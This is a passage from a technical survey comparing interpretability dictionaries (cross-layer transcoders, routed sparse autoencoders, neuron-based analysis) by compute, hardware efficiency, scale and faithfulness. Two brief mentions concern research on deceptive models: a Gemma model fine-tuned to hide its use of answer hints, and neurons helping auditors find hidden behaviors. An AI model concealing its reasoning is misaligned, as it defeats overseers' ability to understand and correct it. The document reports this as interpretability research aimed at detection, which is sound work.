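Network traffic depends on how a team splits the CLT across GPUs. Ameisen and colleagues split it by feature, so the GPUs have to add up partial predictions. Each GPU exchanges predictions for all L layers, rather than for one layer as with a single-layer transcoder, so traffic per GPU grows in proportion to depth. The number of GPUs needed to hold the parameters grows with nearly the square of depth. Zhuo and colleagues later avoided this exchange of predictions by splitting the decoder by output dimension.

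Anthropic had used neither sparse kernels nor the split decoder when it published "Circuit Tracing". One obstacle to using the kernels is that they would skip the gradients that the usual JumpReLU training method sends to some inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues thought that skipping these gradients might do no harm but had not tried it.

### Published sizes and training estimates

Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with 300,000 to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model, and with 300,000 to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest run used about 3 billion tokens on the research model and about 16 billion on Haiku. The largest CLT had a normalized error of about 11.5% with 88 active features per token on the research model, and 21.7% with 235 on Haiku.

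Neither model's dimensions are public, but Ameisen and colleagues also estimated the compute needed to train CLTs on two open models. The last three columns follow from the open models' published dimensions.

| Subject model | CLT features | Training tokens | FLOPs | H100-hours | Parameters | Memory with optimizer state | H100-hours for per-layer transcoders with as many features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
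| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 | 67 billion | 1.1 TB | 29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 | 400 billion | 6.4 TB | 340 |

The estimates match the dense-training figure of six FLOPs per parameter per token and assume that GPUs reach half their peak speed. Sparse kernels would cut the arithmetic by a factor of about 40 for the smaller model and 60 for the larger, but they would not reduce memory use. The larger CLT needs 81 GPUs just to fit in memory during training.

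Public runs have been smaller. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open training library, reports a CLT for the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B with 65,536 features per layer. By the formula above, the CLT has 20 billion parameters, about 16 times as many as the Llama model. Training on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. Dense training at Anthropic's assumed efficiency would have taken about 20 GPU-hours, so a team planning from Anthropic's estimates should allow for much lower efficiency, at least with public software.

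CLT-Forge switches from dense to sparse decoding partway through training. Sparse decoding becomes faster once the number of active features falls to around 100 for a dictionary 32 times as wide as its input, or to about 20 for one eight times as wide. The Llama run fell below 100 active features a third of the way through training.

A CLT also needs activations from every layer, which for this run would have filled about 20 TB. Storing them as compressed 8-bit integers reduced this to around 4 TB, though Draye and colleagues measured a 12.5% error from the rounding. EleutherAI's CLT library, a version of sparsify, stores no activations and supports TopK with specialized sparse kernels.

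*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* compares the training times of CLTs and ordinary SAEs on one 80 GB A100. CLTs took 6.2 hours on GPT-2 Large, 18.2 on Pythia-1B and 34.4 on Gemma-2-2B, three to four times as long as ordinary SAEs. These hours are hard to reconcile with the stated widths, at which the Gemma CLT would have 32 billion parameters and need about 510 GB of memory, including its optimizer state. Dense training would take 170 hours even at the GPU's peak speed. The ratio may be roughly right, but the reported hours are too doubtful to use for estimating training time.

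### CLTs and per-layer transcoders at equal cost

Ameisen and colleagues compared the two designs on the 18-layer model. With the same total number of features, CLTs did better on reconstruction error, sparsity and interpretability. They also produced a better replacement model, which is a copy of the subject model with transcoders in place of the MLPs. With the largest CLT, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on half of the test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens did not inflate the score.

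Two measures describe the attribution graphs. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced through features all the way back to the prompt. The completeness score gives partial credit: it measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features instead of unexplained error. The table gives results on example prompts for designs with 10 million features each.

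| | Per-layer transcoders | CLT |
|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Replacement score | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Completeness score | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The gap is large for the replacement score and small for completeness. A chain breaks if any feature in it is missing, so shorter chains have fewer places to break. Across a larger set of prompts, switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the graph scores more than adding features did.

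Comparing architectures at equal numbers of features favors the CLT, because it has about five times as many parameters in a model of that depth. Ameisen and colleagues report that with equal training compute and dense decoding, CLTs were still better on some measures and comparable on others. CLTs needed so few features to reach a given quality that the savings made up for their extra decoders.

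Researchers from five organizations found much the same on GPT-2 small (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape*). They gave per-layer transcoders 131,072 features per layer and CLTs 32,768, so the two had roughly the same number of parameters. They trained each on 100 million tokens and computed replacement scores on 260 prompts. The CLTs generally scored higher at a given sparsity, but the per-layer transcoders were "not dramatically worse". With sparse kernels, the comparison would favor the CLT further, since it has only a quarter as many features to compute.

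Both tests used shallow models. At equal memory, per-layer transcoders for an L-layer model can have (L + 3)/4 times as many features as a CLT. This ratio is about four for GPT-2 small and five for Anthropic's model, but nearly nine for a 32-layer model and 21 for an 80-layer one. Repeated features should also be more common in deeper models, which would help the CLT, but nobody has published a comparison showing whether this benefit grows as fast as the ratio.

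### Do CLTs skip steps that the model takes?

A shorter chain is an improvement only if it removes only repeated steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example in which the removed steps were not repetitions. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs, and a single neuron in the second layer fires if both are true.

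The trained CLT reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly on all 16 possible inputs, but with enough pressure toward sparsity it used no second-layer features. Eight first-layer features formed a lookup table, four of them for the input combinations that make the whole expression true, and they wrote the final answer directly to the second layer's output. The original network cannot produce the answer without its second-layer neuron. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network recovered both steps, because a first-layer transcoder cannot write to the second layer's output.

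The training objective encourages such shortcuts. When an active feature writes to more layers, it uses no more of the TopK limit and adds little to Anthropic's penalty. Unlike the crosscoder penalty, Anthropic's does not sum decoder lengths across layers, so a feature that writes equally to 16 layers incurs a quarter of the penalty of 16 separate features, and tanh lowers that fraction further.

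The same researchers looked for signs of the problem in language models. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In an open CLT for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the influence on the output came from the first two layers.

They then examined how Gemma predicts "sell" in the text of the MIT software license. In per-layer transcoders, they found a group of late features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features also fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls, and suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling". They found no counterpart in the CLT, and its graph made it look as if the model had simply memorized the license.

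One commenter on the post argued that the license example might only show that this CLT missed one feature. The researchers replied that the loss function makes such misses systematic. Another commenter cared about unfaithfulness only where it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy CLT on inputs other than the 16 it was trained on. The researchers agreed that this would be informative.

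They also acknowledge that a lookup table is easy with 16 inputs but may be infeasible in a real model. In the Gemma case, they concede, the CLT could be right and the per-layer transcoders wrong. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread uses a toy network that computes absolute values to study how ordinary transcoders can also depart from the true mechanism.

Ameisen and colleagues anticipated the risk. In the Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, but the CLT's graph does not show this. They also changed activations in the subject model and checked whether the graphs predicted the effects. One layer later, the predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the errors grew in later layers. Larger CLTs did slightly worse on this test, so adding features does not seem to fix the problem.

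I would use a CLT graph to generate hypotheses about which features matter, then check them by intervention. The graph is weak evidence that a model skipped an intermediate step.

### Cheaper variants

Limiting how many layers each feature can write to would reduce both memory use and the opportunity for shortcuts. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* suggests a window of about five layers, which would reduce the number of decoder matrices in an 80-layer model from 3,240 to 390. The researchers had not trained such a CLT. Windowed crosscoders gave no unusually good trade-off between compute and loss, but that test did not measure faithfulness.

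Ameisen and colleagues suggest another saving, in which all features share the same linear transformations between layers. Each feature would then need only one decoder column of its own. The table compares the options for the 32-layer example, assuming one shared matrix for each pair of layers.

| Design | Parameters | With optimizer state |
|---|---|---|
| Full CLT | 300 billion | 4.8 TB |
| Each feature writes to at most five layers | 98 billion | 1.6 TB |
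| Shared matrices between layers | 43 billion | 0.7 TB |
| Per-layer transcoders | 34 billion | 0.55 TB |

The closest experiments so far are discouraging. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues tried CLTs with tied weights, which fit three times as many features into the same number of parameters but did not outperform full CLTs. They also tried skip transcoders, whose direct linear path from input to output could in principle carry a feature's effect on to later layers. On GPT-2, the skip path lowered reconstruction error but did not improve replacement scores, perhaps because it also passes on errors from earlier layers. It helped somewhat on a Llama model with about a billion parameters, though less than a CLT did. Factored weights are another candidate, but Demou and colleagues tested them on crosscoders, not CLTs.

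Changing the penalty would be simpler than changing the architecture. One commenter who trained CLTs on Qwen 3 tried a penalty that adds up decoder lengths layer by layer, the fix the toy-model researchers considered most promising. It made little difference to how active features were distributed across layers.

### When a CLT is worth the cost

A CLT is worth training when a team wants to trace circuits through a fairly shallow model and will study many prompts. One training run then serves many graphs, each of which takes less human effort to read. The team needs even less compute if it can use a CLT that someone else has trained. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar applied Google's ready-made CLTs for Gemma 3 1B to a version of the model that they had fine-tuned to hide its use of answer hints.

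Per-layer transcoders are the better choice when memory is the limit, when the subject model is deep, or when the goal is to check whether a particular intermediate step took place. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) used them for Llama 3.1 8B and trained them on 32 H200 GPUs. They also suit searches for rare concepts, which depend more on the number of distinct features than on short chains. In the 32-layer example, a CLT with 4.2 million features takes up 4.8 TB. Per-layer transcoders with 37 million features would fit in the same space, but scoring them would take almost nine times as much arithmetic per token.

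## Do fewer operations mean faster training?

A design that needs a tenth of the arithmetic trains ten times faster only if the hardware keeps working at the same rate. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, write this as a product of two ratios for mixture-of-experts (MoE) language models, the kind of model from which the Switch SAE takes its router. For SAEs, it becomes

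time ratio = (FLOPs, routed / FLOPs, dense) × (FLOPs per second, dense / FLOPs per second, routed).

The earlier sections mostly calculated the first ratio. The second is usually above 1, and it can cancel the whole saving. One Switch SAE did 31 times less scoring but trained only 11 times faster. A routed dictionary from October 2026 did a sixteenth of the scoring but trained slightly slower than the wide dictionary it was compared with.

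### Why the hardware slows down

A GPU has to fetch weights from memory before it can use them. At the speeds assumed earlier (4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs and 3 TB per second), it can do about 130 FLOPs in the time it takes to fetch one byte. Each two-byte weight is used for one multiplication and one addition per token, so it must be used for about 130 tokens before the arithmetic takes as long as the fetch. In the running example, a batch of 131,072 tokens gives each of 128 experts about 1,024 tokens, well above that threshold. With 4,096 experts, each gets only 32 tokens, and fetching an expert's weights takes four times as long as using them.

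Splitting one large multiplication into many small ones adds another delay, because each kernel takes time to start, perhaps 5 microseconds. The narrowest experts that Mudide and colleagues trained had 192 features and received about 64 tokens each per batch. An H100 could score one such expert's features for those tokens in about 0.05 microseconds. Scoring all 24,576 features in one dense multiplication would take 0.77 milliseconds, but a program that starts a separate kernel for each of the 128 experts would take 0.64 milliseconds just to start them, losing nearly all of the saving. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) describes the same problem in small MoE language models, where the CPU cannot start kernels fast enough to keep the GPU busy.

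A grouped kernel runs the multiplications for many experts in one launch. PyTorch's *Accelerating MoEs with a Triton Persistent Cache Aware Grouped GEMM Kernel* (GEMM means general matrix multiplication) reports that such a kernel was 1.42 to 2.62 times faster than a loop over the experts for an MoE language model on H100s. *SonicMoE* (2025) presents kernels designed for models with many small experts. With them, 64 H100s trained a language model on 213 billion tokens per day, while 96 H100s with an earlier set of kernels reached 225 billion, so each GPU processed about 1.4 times as many tokens with the new kernels.

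Even grouped kernels run less efficiently when each expert receives too few tokens. Tao and colleagues split one large multiplication into four or eight pieces on an Nvidia B300 GPU, keeping the total arithmetic the same. The pieces ran at 58% to 65% of the speed of the single multiplication with 128 tokens or fewer, and at about 95% with 256 to 4,096 tokens. Sarkar and colleagues warn that treating the experts' work as one dense multiplication can overestimate the hardware's efficiency up to tenfold.

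Tokens also have to reach their experts, a step known as dispatch. The program sorts the activations by expert on a single GPU, or sends them over the network if the experts are spread over several. With 4,096 experts on 512 GPUs, each GPU in the running example would receive about 256 activations of 16 KB each. At 50 GB per second, that takes about 0.08 milliseconds, roughly as long as the arithmetic for routing and scoring them. In an ordinary SAE split by feature, however, every GPU must receive all 131,072 activations, or 2.1 GB. Routing could therefore make communication faster for a dictionary that already fills hundreds of GPUs.

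That estimate assumes the router spreads tokens evenly. If eight GPUs should each receive 1,000 tokens but one receives 2,000, the other seven finish early and sit idle, so the step takes twice as long. Uneven load also slows a single GPU. When Tao and colleagues concentrated the same number of tokens on fewer of a GPU's 16 experts, median throughput fell from about 96% to 89% of the reference speed. They also found a training run in which the usual load-balancing loss, the type Switch SAEs use, improved while the imbalance grew.

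Finally, a router doesn't shorten the optimizer update, which also covers experts that received no tokens. The table adds the update time to the scoring time for the running example on 512 GPUs, leaving out communication and the subject model.

| | Ordinary SAE | 128 experts | 4,096 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | 176 ms | 1.4 ms | 0.2 ms |
| Optimizer update | 5 ms | 5 ms | 5 ms |
| Total | 181 ms | 6.4 ms | 5.2 ms |
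| Reduction in scoring FLOPs | – | 128 times | 2,048 times |
| Reduction in time | – | 28 times | 35 times |

Smaller batches would shrink the gain further, because the update takes just as long for fewer tokens. A wider dictionary would not restore the gain, because the ordinary SAE's scoring time and the update time both grow in proportion to width.

These delays can also change which design is best. Sarkar and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of FLOPs, MoE language models kept improving as they became sparser throughout the tested range. But they estimated with a performance model that the sparsest design would take 1.70 times as long per FLOP as the least sparse one on 512 GPUs. When they fixed the cluster and training time instead, the best design was less sparse. This suggests that an SAE team choosing by training time should use fewer experts than one choosing by FLOPs.

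### Timing the Switch SAE

When Mudide presented the Switch SAE on an online forum in 2024, readers asked whether it trained faster in practice. One reader noticed that the published code scored every feature in every expert and then masked out the experts that the router had not chosen, so it did all the arithmetic that the design is supposed to avoid. Masking an expert gives the same output as skipping it, so the quality results are unaffected. However, those experiments could not have shown that the design saves time.

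Mudide replied that wider ordinary SAEs had taken substantially longer to train on a single GPU, and inferred that scoring was a major bottleneck. The longer training times are weak evidence for this, because a wider SAE also has more weights to fetch and update. Mudide was then working on expert parallelism, which places different experts on different GPUs, and hoped it would shorten training substantially. No timings with expert parallelism seem to have appeared since.

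Another reader asked whether the code used MegaBlocks, a library of efficient kernels for MoE models. The reader later wrote a simple loop over the experts and found it much faster than ordinary matrix multiplication for large dictionaries and batches, but gave no figures.

Louka Ewington-Pitsos reports the clearest published speedup in *Training a sparse autoencoder in less than 30 minutes*. The Switch SAE had 24,576 features in 32 experts and was trained on activations from GPT-2 small. On one cloud GPU with 16 GB of memory, it processed about 190,000 tokens per second, compared with about 17,500 for an ordinary TopK SAE of the same width. It finished 300 million tokens in 26 minutes.

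Each token needed 800 scores (32 for the router and 768 for the chosen expert) instead of 24,576, or about 31 times fewer. Training became 11 times faster, so the GPU was doing useful arithmetic at roughly a third of its former rate. Ewington-Pitsos does not say whether both versions used the same batch size and sparse kernels, so routing may not account for the whole speedup.

The 26 minutes also exclude the time spent running GPT-2, because Ewington-Pitsos had already saved its activations in cloud storage. Standard download tools could sustain no more than 250 MB per second, less than half of the 550 MB per second that the Switch SAE consumed, so the project needed custom code to fetch many files in parallel. In the running example, where an activation takes 16 KB, 550 MB per second would supply only about 34,000 tokens per second, and reading 40 billion tokens would take about two weeks.

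Nobody seems to have published timings of a routed SAE on several GPUs, or of one that uses MegaBlocks or a similar grouped kernel. The closest multi-GPU measurement comes from Zhuo and colleagues, who trained a cross-layer transcoder on 128 GPUs and got most of their speedup from moving less data. Fewer operations did not guarantee faster training for the widest product-key transcoders or faster encoding for the expander SAE.

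### Reusing the subject model's own router

Bistras and Johnson provide the most carefully controlled timing of a routed dictionary so far. They studied a layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an MoE language model whose own router sends each token to eight of the layer's 128 experts. They gave each of the language model's experts a separate dictionary of 512 features. A dictionary is used only when its expert runs, and it reconstructs that expert's output from at most four features. Each token therefore has 4,096 candidate features out of the 65,536 stored, and at most 32 are active.

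Bistras and Johnson compared this design with three controls, all with the same limit on active features. Two ignore which expert produced an output and use only that expert's rank, from first to eighth, in the router's scores for that token. The third keeps the 128 dictionaries but reassigns them to experts at random for each text sequence. They also trained a transcoder version of each layout, which predicts an expert's output from its input.

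| What determines the dictionary | Stored features | Candidates per token | Variance explained, SAE | Variance explained, transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| Rank, wide dictionaries | 65,536 | 65,536 | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| Rank, narrow dictionaries | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| Expert, reshuffled for each sequence | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.387 | 0.118 |

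The wide control has as many parameters as the expert-based design, so parameter count does not explain the difference between them. The narrow control has as many candidates per token as the expert-based design. The reshuffled control matches the design in both parameters and candidates per token but performs worst with both the SAE and the transcoder, so the benefit depends on a stable link between expert and dictionary.

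Part of the advantage comes from the model's structure. Each expert's output has 2,816 numbers but can vary in at most 704 directions, so knowing which expert ran narrows down what the dictionary has to represent. Bistras and Johnson have not measured how much this contributes.

The expert-based design scored a sixteenth as many candidates as the wide control, but it used more chip time (the number of chips multiplied by the running time): 10 to 12% more for the SAE and 10 to 16% more for the transcoder. Bistras and Johnson did not finish profiling the code, but they suspect the extra time comes from dispatch, small matrix multiplications, the optimizer, and a routine that processes the experts' outputs in blocks of fixed capacity.

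A rough calculation suggests that the optimizer is not the main cause. Each update used 16,384 tokens. At the GPU speeds assumed above, scoring would take about 15 milliseconds in the wide control and 1 millisecond in the expert-based design, while updating the 369 million encoder and decoder weights would take about 3 milliseconds in both. If nothing else took time, the expert-based design would be more than four times faster. The timings also include waiting for input data. Long waits would make the difference in arithmetic harder to see, but they would affect both designs, so they would not by themselves make the expert-based one slower.

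Dispatch is a more likely cause, because the wide control is unusually regular. Each of its eight dictionaries receives exactly one output from every token, so every multiplication has the same size. The expert-based design has to sort 131,072 outputs among 128 dictionaries. Each dictionary receives 1,024 on average, but the counts vary, and a frozen router cannot learn to balance them.

Bistras and Johnson state several limits to their results:

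- They tested one layer of one model on one text collection, with three random seeds and only ten million tokens. The wide control might catch up with more training or its own settings.
- They measured only variance explained. They did not test whether people can interpret the features, how much of Gemma's prediction quality survives, or whether different dictionaries learn duplicates.
- They had used the evaluation data while developing an earlier version, and they already knew the expert-based results when they planned the new controls.

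### What a fair timing test would hold fixed

A fair test would train both designs on the same chips, with the same activations, total width, number of active features and numerical precision. Each should use the best kernels available for it. Sparse kernels alone can provide savings of up to sixfold, which would be wrongly attributed to the router if a routed SAE with grouped kernels were compared with an ordinary SAE that multiplies by all the zeros. The measured training time should include dispatch, optimizer updates and waiting for data, and a profile should show how long each takes.

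Large batches help a routed SAE use the hardware efficiently, but they can worsen the result of a run that stops early. The test should therefore cover several batch sizes, with the learning rate retuned for each.

The most useful measure would be the time each design needs to reach the same quality, and the expert-based dictionaries look much better on it. After five million tokens, the SAE version explained 0.508 of the variance, more than the wide control's 0.481 after ten million. If chip time is proportional to tokens, the SAE version passed the control's final score in at most 56% of the control's training time. The transcoder version had passed its control after two million tokens, in less than a quarter of the time. However, the runs were short, and the wide control may have been poorly tuned. The gain also probably comes more from knowing which expert ran than from skipping arithmetic.

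Variance explained is also too narrow a target for very wide dictionaries. A timing test should count distinct live features and check how many rare concepts each dictionary represents.

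## Which designs have been used for the largest dictionaries?

The largest known dictionaries score every feature on every token, as an ordinary SAE does. None of the runs in the table below used a router or a factored encoder. Of the designs meant to reduce compute or improve quality, sparse kernels, Matryoshka training and dictionaries that span several layers have all reached a million features.

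Since 2024, public releases have mostly added more dictionaries rather than wider ones. Google's Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of five Gemma 3 models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEs trained at Alibaba for every layer of two small Qwen3 models and nine layers of a third. It also compares earlier open releases, including Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope. The table gives training tokens and compute where they are known.

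| Builder and date | Subject model | Features per dictionary | Dictionaries | Training tokens | Architecture | Stated compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 1, 4 and 34 million | 3 | – | ReLU with L1 penalty | – |
| OpenAI, June 2024 | GPT-4 | 16 million | 1 | 40 billion | TopK, sparse kernels | – |
| Google, 2024 (Gemma Scope) | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | 16,000 to 1 million | over 2,000 | 4 to 16 billion | JumpReLU | over 20% of GPT-3's training compute |
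| Llama Scope, October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 32,000 and 128,000 | 256 | – | TopK | – |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | 18-layer research model | up to 10 million | 1 at this size | 3 billion | CLT | – |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | up to 30 million | 1 at this size | 16 billion | CLT | – |
| Google, December 2025 (Gemma Scope 2) | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 16,000 to 1 million | over 7,500 | – | JumpReLU with Matryoshka training, plus crosscoders and CLTs | – |
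| Qwen-Scope, May 2026 | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | 32,000 to 80,000 | – | – | TopK | – |
| Alibaba, June 2026 | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B | 16,000 and 65,000 | about 450 | 5 to 9 billion | JumpReLU | 14 Nvidia H20 GPUs, hours not stated |

The widths are not directly comparable. Only about 12 million of the 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet were live, and the 30 million on Haiku are spread over all its layers. The "millions" in He and colleagues' title also refers to a total across layers and sites, which is about 9 million features at one sparsity setting. Their widest single dictionary has 65,536.

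In the grid that McDougall and colleagues published for Gemma Scope 2, each layer has 12 SAEs (three sites, two widths, two sparsity levels) and eight transcoders, and all 20 have a second version for the instruction-tuned model. Across the five models' 188 layers, that makes about 7,500 dictionaries. Four layers of each model also have a wider range of sizes, and the residual-stream SAEs reach a million features only in those layers.

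Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters. The stored data is about 170 times what one layer of the running example would need. At that scale, handling the data is a large part of the work, and an encoder that uses less compute doesn't reduce that part.

### How the large runs saved compute

Anthropic's 2024 run used an ordinary encoder and saved compute mainly through planning. Templeton and colleagues chose the residual stream partly because it has fewer dimensions than the MLP layer, so each feature takes less compute to train. They also trained a series of small SAEs to find the best split of compute between more features and more training steps, then extrapolated to 34 million features.

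OpenAI combined sparse kernels with sharding and its remedies for dead features. Anthropic's CLTs used neither sparse kernels nor a split decoder.

Gemma Scope 2 used more of the available efficiency techniques than any other run in the table. McDougall and colleagues adapted OpenAI's kernels for their multi-layer dictionaries, so the amount of arithmetic grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. They also split the decoder weights across many devices and made few copies of the dictionary, because copies have to exchange gradients after every batch.

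Their most original saving was to build each multi-layer dictionary from SAEs they had already trained. Simply joining the SAEs would have given the new dictionary several copies of any concept that persists across layers. McDougall and colleagues avoided this in three steps:

1. Starting with the earliest layer, they took features from the beginning of each SAE's list, where Matryoshka training tends to put the broadest ones.
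2. For each feature they took, they crossed off the most similar feature in each later layer's SAE. They measured similarity by the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder column and the later feature's encoder row.
3. They began training with a high target for the number of active features, based on the SAEs they had combined, and lowered it over 50,000 steps.

Initializing a crosscoder from single-layer SAEs shortened training because single-layer SAEs train faster and are easier to run in parallel. The crosscoder's decoder columns still pointed in much the same directions at the end of training. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that the single-layer features were a good approximation. It could also mean that the crosscoder stayed close to its starting point and never learned features it would have learned if trained from scratch.

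They saved compute on the instruction-tuned models in the same way, by starting from the base models' SAEs and training them further on chat data. Even so, they trained CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

### Why the large runs did not use routers

Both 2024 teams suggested that a mixture of experts might allow wider dictionaries. A year later, Ameisen and colleagues mentioned such designs among promising work by others, but kept an ordinary encoder for their cross-layer transcoders (CLTs).

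McDougall et al. chose JumpReLU because they consider it slightly better than the alternatives, and they largely kept the methods of their previous release. They write that they are "less excited" about research into new SAE architectures than about studying circuits and debugging strange model behavior. He et al. also chose JumpReLU for its quality. None of these teams gives a reason for rejecting routers in particular.

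One likely reason is that a router saves little at the widths in the open releases. Gemma 3 27B has d = 5,376 and takes about 5.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs to process a token. Scoring 16,384 features takes 0.3% of that, 262,144 features take 5%, and a million take 21%.

A router would be more useful for dictionaries at all 62 layers, because scoring 262,144 features at every layer takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the model. But Google trained with batches of 4,096 tokens, so each of 128 experts would have received only about 32 tokens per batch, well short of the 130 or so needed to keep a GPU busy. Google would have needed larger batches or far fewer experts to get most of the benefit.

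Builders also have little evidence about how encoders that use less compute behave at large widths. The main Switch SAE comparison stopped at 196,608 features, the KronSAE test on Pythia used 262,144, and the widest product-key transcoder had about 295,000. The hierarchical SAE that matched an ordinary one with a quarter of the compute had about 524,000 child features. With 64 children per parent, 16,384 parents would give just over a million.

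A team planning a dictionary with tens of millions of features would therefore have to test the router at a new scale. The ordinary encoder requires more arithmetic, but OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that it works at that width.

### The case for using neurons instead

Designing wide dictionaries that take less compute is useful only if researchers need wide dictionaries. Each MLP neuron already adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so the neurons are a dictionary that needs no training. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because most neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts.

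Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the field had misread the evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, had been easy to interpret. When Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret.

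Cammarata also reinterprets a well-known example of superposition from the same network, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and a colleague had thought later neurons would recover the car feature from this combination of neurons, but none did.

In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures are extensions of a single concept. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain the string "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included.

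In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested related claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Setting the weakest 92.2% of its expert neurons' activations to zero raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents describe neurons. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

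In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (Anthropic, 2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the Gospels, and in both cases it promotes the name "John". It would look like a mixture if judged only by what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

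They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If that holds generally, it also supports sharing one SAE across layers, since a shared SAE needs each concept to keep the same direction from layer to layer.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers steered models with individual neurons about as well as with trained methods. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models.

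Two other papers suggest that learned dictionaries add less than their training compute would imply. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares MLP units with dictionaries from the Gemma and Llama releases. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) concludes that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If so, part of a transcoder's training compute goes into relearning units that the subject model already has.

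### The case for continuing with wide dictionaries

The widest SAEs decompose the residual stream, which carries the outputs of attention layers as well as MLPs, so MLP neurons describe only part of it. The residual stream's individual coordinates are much harder to interpret than SAE features. Gao and colleagues collected 61 classification tasks for known concepts and, for each task, trained a separate classifier on each feature and kept the best one. SAE features did substantially better than residual-stream coordinates, and wider SAEs generally did better than narrower ones.

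Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Wide Experts*, found a similar difference in a small 19-layer model. They scored how much better a description fitted its own feature than a different feature. SAE features scored 0.489, and the coordinates of the MLP outputs scored 0.375. They then designed a model to have more readable coordinates, which scored 0.523. An SAE trained on that model scored 0.556, so the more readable coordinates did not make the SAE redundant. Neither study compares SAEs with the neurons inside the MLPs, so both are compatible with Cammarata's findings.

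The number of neurons in a model is also fixed. Qwen3-32B has 25,600 in each of its 64 layers, or about 1.6 million in total. Counting positive and negative activations separately gives 3.3 million possible features, about a tenth of the width of Anthropic's largest SAE. Templeton and colleagues extrapolate that capturing very rare concepts would require around a billion live features.

A model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons, but a researcher then has to find the right combination. In Cammarata's smaller image networks, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for specific kinds. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of those neurons represent related concepts. A wide dictionary could represent such a combination with a single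 entry.

Dictionaries also give shorter descriptions of what is active than neurons do. If the result from Tigges and colleagues carried over to Qwen3-32B, keeping the strongest 7.8% of activations would leave about 128,000 neurons per token. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku used 235 features per token, although its reconstruction error was 21.7%. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and a single prediction may depend on only a few of the remaining neurons. By tracing individual predictions, Arora and colleagues found that neurons can be as sparse as SAE features.

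Shone and Dunlap found that neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples. This shows that reading individual neurons misses information that training can recover, though a wide SAE might not match the classifiers either.

The tests of neuron descriptions are also inconclusive, because telling a neuron's passages from random text is easier than telling them from passages on nearly the same subject. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) expects some of the findings to transfer to the labs' private models, but points out that outsiders cannot check whether the techniques work on undisclosed architectures. Still, researchers have used wide dictionaries to find interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4.

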